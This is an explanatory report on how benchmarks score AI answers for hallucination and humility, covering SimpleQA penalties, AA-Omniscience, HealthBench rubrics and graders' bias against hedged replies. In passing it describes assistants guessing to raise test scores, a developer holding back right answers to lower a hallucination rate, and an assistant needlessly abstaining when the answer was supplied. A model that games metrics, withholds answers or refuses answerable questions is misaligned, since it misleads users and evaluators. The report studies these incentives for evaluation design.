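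The corresponding threshold is 2/51, or 3.9%. For every 100 questions, the older model attempted 51 more than the newer one, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Those extra attempts succeeded about 4% of the time, so they were worth making only for someone who would accept a success rate that low.

| Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
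| 0.04 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

SimpleQA itself has no built-in penalty. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its creators combined the three counts into an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all $N$ questions and the right answers among the questions attempted:

$$F = \frac{2\,N_{\text{right}}}{N + N_{\text{attempted}}}$$

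By this measure gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.30 and o4-mini 0.24, so the F-score ranks them in the same order as the penalty does. It still encourages a good deal of guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, $2p$ to the top, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is more than half of the current $F$. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that includes any answer with a better than 15% chance of being right. The threshold rises as a model improves but can never pass 50%, so weaker models can gain from guesses that are less likely to be right.

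In 2025, Google researchers selected 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA to remove wrong labels and near-duplicates. The resulting set, *SimpleQA Verified*, kept the F-score as its main measure.

### Why most tests reward guessing

OpenAI released its SimpleQA comparison alongside a paper by Adam Kalai, two of his colleagues and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. The paper explains in two stages why models hallucinate, or make up plausible statements.

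A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and his co-authors show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible false statements. They then test the classifier on a mixture that is half true statements and half false ones. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ of them, the share of false statements that the model generates satisfies

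$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $V$ is the set of true statements and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after this stage. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is also small, because every right date has 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

Models are most prone to error on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of the planning committee's chairman in 1963 is a similar kind of fact.

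A model could avoid all these errors by abstaining, and developers could teach it to do so in later training. According to the paper, developers have little reason to do this because the tests they compete on give no credit for abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will outscore the one that abstains. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, and found that nine mark replies only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade conversations from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could still score below a passable reply with made-up content.

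The mathematics is sound, but it concerns only test scores. The claim that those scores shape how developers train their models is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it with a training experiment. The claim fits some evidence from AbstentionBench, where abstention dropped in one series of training checkpoints after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. But developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI itself trained a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards.

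### Stating the threshold in the question

The paper's remedy is to change existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than, for example, 75% confident, and would list the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". (The paper prints a 2-point penalty for wrong answers at this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Several Indian entrance exams and the American Mathematics Competitions have similarly penalized wrong answers or given credit for blanks, and their instructions explain the scoring.

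Earlier hallucination tests also used penalties, but most did not tell the model what they were. The paper argues that this makes a fair comparison impossible. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly for different purposes, and the choice of penalty decides which scores higher. Once the question states the threshold, the best behaviour is the same for every model, and one model can be best at every threshold.

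An evaluator can then repeat the test with several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises. In the ideal pattern, which the paper calls behavioural calibration, the model answers when its chance of being right is above $t$ and abstains when it is below, at every threshold $t$. With this test, the evaluator doesn't have to extract a percentage from the model or work out whether "passed" and "approved" are the same answer.

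*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the argument, published in *Nature*. The accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments*, tests four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining. The proposal depends on such experiments because announcing a penalty achieves nothing if it doesn't change how models answer.

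The 2025 paper accepts that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it would do, but says that harm varies too much between uses for this to be practical. It argues that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if everyone can see it. A fair threshold can still be irrelevant to some users, because a ranking at a threshold of 0.9 is little help to someone who wants a decent guess for a pub quiz. Testing at several thresholds would help both that person and users who need more reliable answers, but it multiplies the work.

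The paper also acknowledges that three categories are too few. An answer wrong by a day is scored the same as one wrong by a century, and a long biography with one false detail counts as an error. Some questions are too ambiguous for any grader to resolve from the text alone. For instance, a user who asks about "phones" may have meant landlines.

High penalties also magnify grading errors. With a penalty of 9, a model whose right answer is marked wrong loses 9 points instead of gaining 1, a difference of 10 points. Two such errors in 100 questions lower the total by 20 points, which could easily be more than the gap between two good models. Any benchmark that adopts the proposal will need a more accurate answer key than it needed before.

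The most serious limitation for a chatbot is that its users don't state thresholds. Someone who asks how the council voted won't add that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model could follow such instructions perfectly in a test and still guess whenever they are missing, so the test measures whether a model can act on its uncertainty rather than whether it does so unprompted.

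### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs a widely followed leaderboard with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. For example, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. They answer from memory, without search, so the test evaluates models rather than assistants.

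According to the prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't include the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that is 40% sure can't determine that it should abstain. The test therefore falls short of OpenAI's proposal, which is to state the penalty in the prompt.

A language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, where the right answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct. The main result, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is

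$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{right}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

so partial answers and abstentions both count as 0. The score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only for a model with more right answers than wrong ones.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models managed that. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had one of the two best accuracies, 39%, but gave so many wrong answers that its net score was about −10. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

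Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the progress since 2025 doesn't come from an easier test.

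At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (next setting down), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

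These figures give rough rates of right and wrong answers for two of the leaders. Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These rates make it possible to compare the two under other penalties.

| Penalty | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
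| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Carbon's lead over Fable depends on the penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of 0.5, their scores are nearly equal. Fable gives more right answers, and someone who can tolerate a few errors or easily check the answers might reasonably prefer it.

### What a hallucination rate hides

The hallucination rate in the leaderboard is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right:

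$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N - N_{\text{right}}}$$

The hallucination rate measures only how a model handled the questions it did not get right. This avoids the problem with simple counts of abstentions, which depend on how much the model knows.

Because of its name, readers could easily mistake the hallucination rate for the percentage of a model's answers that are false. This table shows how much the two can differ, using made-up assistants each tested on 100 questions.

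| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant D | 68 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 19% | 52 |
| Assistant E | 30 | 21 | 49 | 30% | 41% | 9 |
| Assistant E after learning 20 more answers | 50 | 21 | 29 | 42% | 30% | 29 |

E has a much lower hallucination rate than D, even though it makes more errors and its answers are twice as likely to mislead a user. D's rate is high because it answers so many questions correctly that only 32 remain in the calculation, and it answers half of those instead of abstaining.

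The last row shows what happens if E learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It makes no new errors and its users are better off, yet its hallucination rate rises from 30% to 42% because the same 21 errors are now a larger share of fewer failures. A developer who wanted only to lower the rate would therefore have a reason to hold back right answers.

Something similar happened among the real models at the launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong, and more than half of the answers it gave were false. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku could suit systems that pass difficult questions on to a search tool. That makes sense for a model that is good at noticing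 when it doesn't know, but a person who relied on Haiku's answers alone would have been worse off than one who relied on Opus's.

The current leaders show the same effect. Fable's figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, which sounds very bad for a model that answered 68% of very hard questions correctly. Argon's rate of 4% is excellent, but it ranked no higher than third by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It gave no answer or a partial one on at least roughly half of the test.

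### The assistant that always abstains

An assistant that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a net score of 0. When AA-Omniscience launched, that score would have ranked fourth of 36, ahead of GPT-5 and every other model that gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but add that no real model came close to always abstaining. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

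The silent assistant ranks high partly because the company kept questions that leading models found difficult, so most models were bound to get more wrong than right if they kept answering. On an easy test with the same rules, those models might score 80, and the silent assistant would still score 0 and rank last. A net score of zero means that a model's answers do as much harm as good, assuming that one error cancels one right answer, but the level of quality it represents depends on the test.

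The ranking is correct for a user who accepts that assumption and would act on every answer without checking. For that user, an assistant that is wrong more often than right is worse than none. But few people use assistants that way. They can check answers that matter, ignore ones that look odd, and stop asking about topics where the assistant has been wrong before, which makes a fallible assistant more valuable than one that always abstains.

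Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to 0.5. The silent assistant would still score 0, but GPT-5 would rise from about −10 to about 14 and Haiku from about −6 to 5. But the change would also lower the threshold for guessing, because models would gain from any guess with a better than one in three chance of being right. No single penalty both discourages poor guesses and guarantees that a silent assistant comes last. It is easier to keep the penalty and publish coverage, the share of questions that receive a substantive answer, next to the score. Readers could then see when an assistant scored 0 by answering nothing.

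Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. It includes accuracy, weighted at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, but not the net score. An assistant that abstained on every question would get the whole 5% and none of the 10%.

Truly unanswerable questions raise a further difficulty. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with known answers. If a test asks about the invented Tenants' Charter, abstaining is the ideal reply, but it earns 0, the same as failing to name the capital of France. An evaluator could give a full point for abstaining on such questions. That changes the threshold for all the others, because the assistant doesn't know which kind of question it is facing. If it thinks there is a probability $u$ that the question has no answer, abstaining is worth $u$ on average, and answering pays only when

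$$p > \frac{k+u}{1+k}$$

With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a 20% suspicion that the question is a trick raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 60%. An assistant that never answers also benefits, scoring 40 on a test where 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately avoids rewarding silence, since that assistant then gets full marks on the unanswerable questions and nothing on the answerable ones.

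### Where hedged answers fit

Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, the score for a hedged answer can depend on how the hedge is worded. In one example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the model replies that it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the instructions classify the reply as not attempted. The model gets no credit for narrowing the answer to two names, and it would have lost nothing if both had been wrong. A reply of "I think it was Carl Ginet" would probably count as correct and earn the same point as a flat assertion.

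OpenAI took a position on this in the first version of its Model Spec, published in May 2024, which ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

By September 2025, OpenAI was summarizing the document's position more loosely, saying that it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

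The five-part ranking is reasonable, but a ranking alone doesn't tell an assistant when to hedge. For that, each outcome needs a number of points. Suppose a hedged answer earns $h$ points if it is right and loses $m$ if it is wrong, with $h$ below 1 and $m$ below $k$. Hedging then beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{m}{h+m}$$

and an unqualified answer beats a hedged one when

$$p > \frac{k-m}{(1-h)+(k-m)}$$

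The builder example again provides realistic numbers, with one point worth £100. This example assumes that he orders the timber after an unqualified yes, checks first after a hedged yes, and does nothing after an abstention. Checking costs him £60.

| Reply | If the council approved the plan | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified yes | +1 | −4 |
| Hedged yes | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

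These values agree with the Model Spec's order. Under the formulas, the assistant should abstain below 60% confidence, hedge between 60% and 85%, and answer without a hedge above that. The builder would switch from doing nothing to checking, and from checking to ordering, at the same two points. Hedging belongs in the scheme because it changes what he does.

Giving hedged answers half the points and half the penalty never makes hedging the best choice. With $k = 1$, $h = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$, both formulas give 50%, so the assistant does better with an unqualified answer when its confidence is above 50% and better by abstaining when it is below. To make hedging worthwhile, the evaluator has to cut the penalty by a larger proportion than the reward, as the builder's numbers do.

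The evaluator also shouldn't penalize hedging too lightly, or assistants will attach "I may be wrong" to everything. The builder's numbers also discourage this. If an assistant is certain of an answer, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, it loses 0.6 of a point by hedging. At 90% confidence, an unqualified answer earns 0.5 on average and a hedged one 0.3.

A scheme that gives points for hedging still scores every abstention 0. The builder gained nothing from "I don't know", but he could expect to gain £30 from the reply that sent him to the clerk's office. Both replies get the same score when scoring depends only on whether the assistant answered.

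## Rubrics and the graders who apply them

A grader needs a rubric to give the reply about the clerk's office more credit than a bare "I don't know". A rubric is a written statement of what to look for in a reply and how much each feature is worth. Rubrics differ mainly in how much they leave to the grader's judgement.

An overall rating, such as helpfulness from 1 to 10, leaves nearly everything to the grader, and graders may not even agree on the scale's range. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) used 185 chatbot conversations that people had rated on ten qualities. The scale for relevance ran from 0 to 100, but most ratings fell between 6 and 10, so many raters had probably assumed a ten-point scale.

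Describing each level reduces this problem by tying the number to something the grader can see in the reply. On Okumura's scale for causal caution, a vague reservation scores 1 and a specific alternative explanation scores 2. The grader still has to pick one level for a reply that is good in some respects and poor in others.

A checklist avoids that by splitting the judgement into criteria. Each criterion is a statement that is true or false of the reply, such as "Tells the user that it has no web search". If the statement is true, the reply gains points, or loses them if the criterion describes harmful content. Readers can then see where a reply gained and lost points.

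The evaluator can write criteria for each question or save a great deal of work by using the same ones for every question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reduced thousands of question-specific medical criteria to 29 general ones. But with general criteria, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models score 490 pairs of right and wrong answers to medical questions, using rubrics of increasing specificity. The results depended heavily on the grader when the criteria were general, and much less when they were specific. Farrow and colleagues then removed the criteria that checked particular facts from the most specific rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the share in which the right answer scored higher, counting ties as half, fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

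For an unverifiable question, the evaluator knows what information the assistant had and can write specific criteria about that, but can't write a criterion that checks the answer itself.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a large rubric-based test of medical conversations, in May 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with about ten criteria on average, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The test also includes 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations and were validated by several physicians.

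Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, global health, health data tasks, adapting to the user's expertise, depth of response, and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and following instructions.

A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn:

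$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j > 0} p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Only positive points count in the denominator. In the version that Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe, a negative result becomes 0.

One of their examples is a reply to a clinician whose patient with haemophilia won't stop bleeding. The reply earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, but missed 8 for the dose of a clotting treatment and 10 for telling the clinician to call for help at once. It lost another 10 for leaving that instruction out. Its total was −3 out of 25, which becomes 0. Adding a sentence with the instruction to call for help would have raised the score to 17 out of 25, or 68%.

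The theme on responding under uncertainty tests whether the assistant expresses doubt when the evidence is weak or the case is unclear. In many of the conversations, OpenAI's physicians labelled the uncertainty "reducible" if the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, and "irreducible" if the question had no settled medical answer.

In an example from this theme, a user demands to know the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. One criterion gives 5 points for appropriate hedging, and another gives 5 points for answering the query and recommending professional advice. Ravichandran and colleagues gave full marks to a reply that said it couldn't diagnose the headache and recommended seeing a professional. But the reply didn't name a cause, so it arguably met only half of the second criterion. Splitting that criterion in two would have shown whether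 the rubric's author wanted a guess at the cause.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for "met" and for "not met", then averages the two. This stops a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

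According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI claimed at the launch that GPT-4.1 and another of its models, o3, gave better replies than doctors. GPT-4.1 was therefore grading its own replies against doctors' replies.

OpenAI followed with *HealthBench Professional* in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, and three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric. To discourage padding, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters a response runs beyond 2,000. The company again claimed to have outperformed doctors, this time with GPT-5.4, which also graded the responses.

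Newer models don't always score higher on the original test. On its 1,000 hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues list GPT-5 at 46 out of 100, GPT-5.1 at 40 and GPT-5.2 at 42. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1, or 33.1 after adjusting for length. The site doesn't record which grader produced that score, and a shorter reply has less room to meet criteria, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model gives worse medical advice.

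### A rubric for the council question

The same method works for the question about last night's council vote. The rubric below assumes that the assistant cannot search and that 70% of plans that reach a final vote pass.

| Dimension | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | Makes clear that it doesn't know the result | +4 |
| Humility | Explains correctly why: the vote came after its information ends, and it can't search | +4 |
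| Humility | States as fact a detail it can't have, such as a vote count | −8 |
| Helpfulness | Names a place where the user can get the result | +6 |
| Helpfulness | Gives relevant information about the likely result, and its basis | +4 |
| Calibration | Conveys a chance of approval between 60% and 80% (not scored if the reply conveys no chance) | +5 |

The four replies from the start of the report score as follows.

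| Reply | Humility (of 8) | Helpfulness (of 10) | Calibration (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, by seven votes to four." | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Probably yes. Councils tend to approve plans that get as far as a final vote, but I haven't seen the result." | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| "I don't know." | 4 | 0 | Not scored |
| "I can't tell you, because the meeting took place after my information ends…" (with the website and the clerk's office) | 8 | 6 | Not scored |

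A grader might disagree with the 5 points for "probably", because people read the word differently. The reply about the clerk's office loses 4 points for helpfulness because it gives no idea of the likely result. If it added "About 70% of plans that reach a final vote pass", it would get full marks in all three columns. So on this question, an assistant doesn't have to give up any humility to be helpful.

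Small changes to the rubric would produce very different scores. If the evaluator replaced the first two humility criteria with "Contains a phrase such as 'I'm not certain'", an assistant could earn 8 points with "I'm not certain, but it passed by seven votes to four". Only the deduction for the vote count would cancel those points. A strict grader would give nothing to the reply about the clerk's office because it doesn't contain the phrase, even though it explains exactly what the assistant can't know.

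Adding "Expresses appropriate uncertainty" under calibration would give the words "I haven't seen the result" points for both humility and calibration, and would give a bare "I don't know" full marks for calibration even though it states no probability. Over many questions the two scores would rise and fall together, and a reader could mistake this for a finding about assistants. HealthBench has a milder version of this overlap. Its accuracy axis includes signalling uncertainty, so a criterion about hedging can count towards both the accuracy score and the score for the uncertainty theme. In the haemophilia example, two criteria covered the same missing instruction, which made a difference of 20 points.

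An evaluator could also give helpfulness points for "Answers directly, without caveats". No reply could then get full marks for both helpfulness and humility, because humility requires a caveat. A study using this rubric would find a tradeoff even if users didn't mind the caveat. A better rubric would deduct points only for repetitive or irrelevant caveats.

The rubric in the table has a gap of its own, because it can't detect needless caution. An assistant could memorize the reply about the clerk's office and give it to everyone. To catch this, the evaluator needs the question's answerable twin, with last night's minutes pasted above it, and a separate rubric:

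| Criterion for the twin | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the result in the minutes, seven votes to four in favour | +10 |
| Declines to give the result, or casts doubt on it without reason | −10 |

On the twin, "Yes, by seven votes to four" earns all 10 points and the reply about the clerk's office loses 10.

### Errors that the rubric's author didn't expect

A reply can meet every positive criterion and still contain a serious error that no criterion mentions. To measure how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues copied o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into each copy, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included overconfidence, fabricated evidence, wrong doses and failure to ask for missing information. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered replies and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change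 the diagnosis or treatment.

The original and altered replies most often got the same score. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won only 0.599 of HealthBench pairs, where 0.5 is chance. It won most of the time for only three of the 13 kinds of error. On HealthBench Professional, the rubrics did barely better than chance, possibly because they averaged about two criteria per question in the sample, compared with eleven in HealthBench. Question-specific criteria detected errors somewhat better than shared ones (0.61 against 0.54).

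These errors are artificial, and nobody had checked that the original replies were free of mistakes. Clinicians also disagreed more about overconfidence than about wrong doses, because overconfidence changes how sure the reader feels but may not change the treatment. Even so, a high rubric score doesn't rule out unfounded claims by the assistant.

One of two remedies Farrow and colleagues tried was to add a criterion for each known kind of error. This caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the grader could not verify whether studies existed, and it flagged some real ones as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

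The other remedy was to split each reply into claims and search for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given equal scores, this method caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, but an evaluator who used this method to deduct points would need a person to check the flags.

### Agreement between graders

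Two graders can agree often just because one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of cases in which the graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each grader gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

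The grader that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstentions matched people's labels on 88% of replies. That could make it a good grader or a rather poor one, depending on how many of the replies were abstentions. If half were, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. If only a tenth were, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be 0.33.

HealthBench's physicians show a similar difference. They agreed on 77.5% of cases, but because they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders, as 94% do.

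Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts and found that differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had been ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

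Graders can apparently agree about replies to questions that nobody can answer, which is encouraging for tests of humility. Of all the themes, uncertainty had the lowest disagreement (19.2%) and seeking context had the highest (30.0%). An evaluator might get better agreement on incomplete questions by telling graders exactly what is missing and whether the assistant should have asked for it. The effect would probably be modest, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

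### How language models grade expressed doubt

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but a language model can match people on average and still grade one kind of reply unfairly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. The benchmark takes 2,000 replies to factual questions that people had already marked as right or wrong, then adds an expression of certainty to one version of each reply and a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", to another. Five language models graded all the versions and were given the correct answer, so a hedge shouldn't have changed the verdict.

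The table gives the share of GPT-4's right answers that each grader marked as right.

| Grader | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The figures for GPT-4 Turbo come from the study's separate results for its two question sets. The study's main table appears to have swapped the model's figures for right and wrong answers, which makes GPT-4 Turbo look as if it favoured hedges.

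Some of the hedges, such as "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", could make it unclear whether a reply had answered the question. Human graders were still about as accurate with hedges as without them. Three people graded each version of 100 replies, and their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. They agreed with one another less on the hedged replies, where the average kappa was 0.676 compared with 0.786 without hedges, though different people graded each version.

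The bias can reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared replies from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies, that share fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on such a grader would conclude that hedging had made the model much worse.

All of these graders are old, but later work has found the same preference. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score answers to job interview questions in a confident and a hedged version. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the confident ones higher. An interviewer might have reasons to prefer a confident candidate, so this is weaker evidence of error than EMBER's, where the hedged answer was correct. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 also scored hedged answers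 too low, and human preference data has a similar bias.

### Length and family

Earlier research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that language models also tend to prefer long replies, more than people do. On unverifiable questions, this bias favours an assistant that pads its lack of an answer with general remarks over one that only gives the clerk's phone number. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases, including length bias, and found that even strong graders, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

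The same review reports that language models favour their own writing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the preference for replies from the grader's own family of models at 10–25%, and the preference for longer replies at 10–20%. Both are summary figures from a guide for developers, so they are only rough. They are still large enough to cast doubt on close comparisons in which a company's model grades its own replies, as in both versions of HealthBench and in Okumura's study.

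### Remedies

EMBER tried to correct the bias against hedges by changing the instructions to Llama 3 70B. One version included a warning that expressions of confidence in a reply "may be deceiving". Another required it to reason in writing before giving a verdict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the grader lost because of hedges under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Marking a right answer on its own | Choosing a right answer over an unhedged wrong one |
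|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With a warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With written reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

Written reasoning more than halved the penalty when the grader compared two replies, but more than quadrupled it when the grader judged one reply at a time. The study's text describes both methods as improvements, but only the comparisons improved. The model may have used the extra space to generate arguments that a hedged reply didn't commit to an answer. Rubric graders usually judge one reply at a time, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that written reasoning will make the scores for hedged replies fair.

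In the hiring study, three correction methods narrowed the gap between confident and hedged answers overall, but some models kept their bias or became more biased.

Reasoning seems to reduce graders' preference for longer replies. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared graders with and without reasoning, and those without it were particularly prone to this bias, with an average consistency of about 74%. A deduction for length, like the one in HealthBench Professional, addresses the bias more directly, but it would also penalize a reply that needed the extra space to explain what the assistant couldn't know.

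The usual advice for avoiding own-family bias is to choose a grader from a different company. Farrow and colleagues regraded their HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 and found that ties were still the most common result. Changing the grader can remove a preference for one company's style, but it can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

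## Testing live assistants

Most evaluators test assistants through a developer interface, but members of the public use an app. The instructions, search tool and other features that the company adds to the app can raise or lower an assistant's scores, even when the underlying model is the same.

| Part of the product | Effect on a humility score | Effect on a helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Raise it if they include today's date or permit "I don't know" | Lower it if they put a topic off limits |
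| Search | Can lower it on questions that have no answer | Raises it when the answer is online |
| Routing, which sends each question to one of several models | Varies with the model that happens to reply | May lower it on hard questions that look easy |
| Memory of earlier chats | Can make "I don't know your address" a needless abstention | Raises it on private questions, such as whether the user's house is inside the plan's boundary |
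| Silent updates | Can change it between two tests | Same |
| Variation from day to day | Makes a single reply a poor guide | Same |

An evaluator can start each test from a fresh account to remove the effect of memory, and can repeat questions to measure how much the answers vary. The company controls the instructions, routing and updates, so the evaluator can do little more about them than record the date and the product.

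Company policy can make an assistant look humbler than it is. Before the British general election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* put 100 election questions to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often didn't. If Gemini was following a company rule about elections, it was refusing to answer, not admitting ignorance, but an outsider may not be able to tell that from the reply alone. Two products from one company can also differ. *Can you trust AI*, by the British consumer organization Which?, compared Gemini with the AI Overviews above Google's search results and warned readers not to expect the same behaviour from both.

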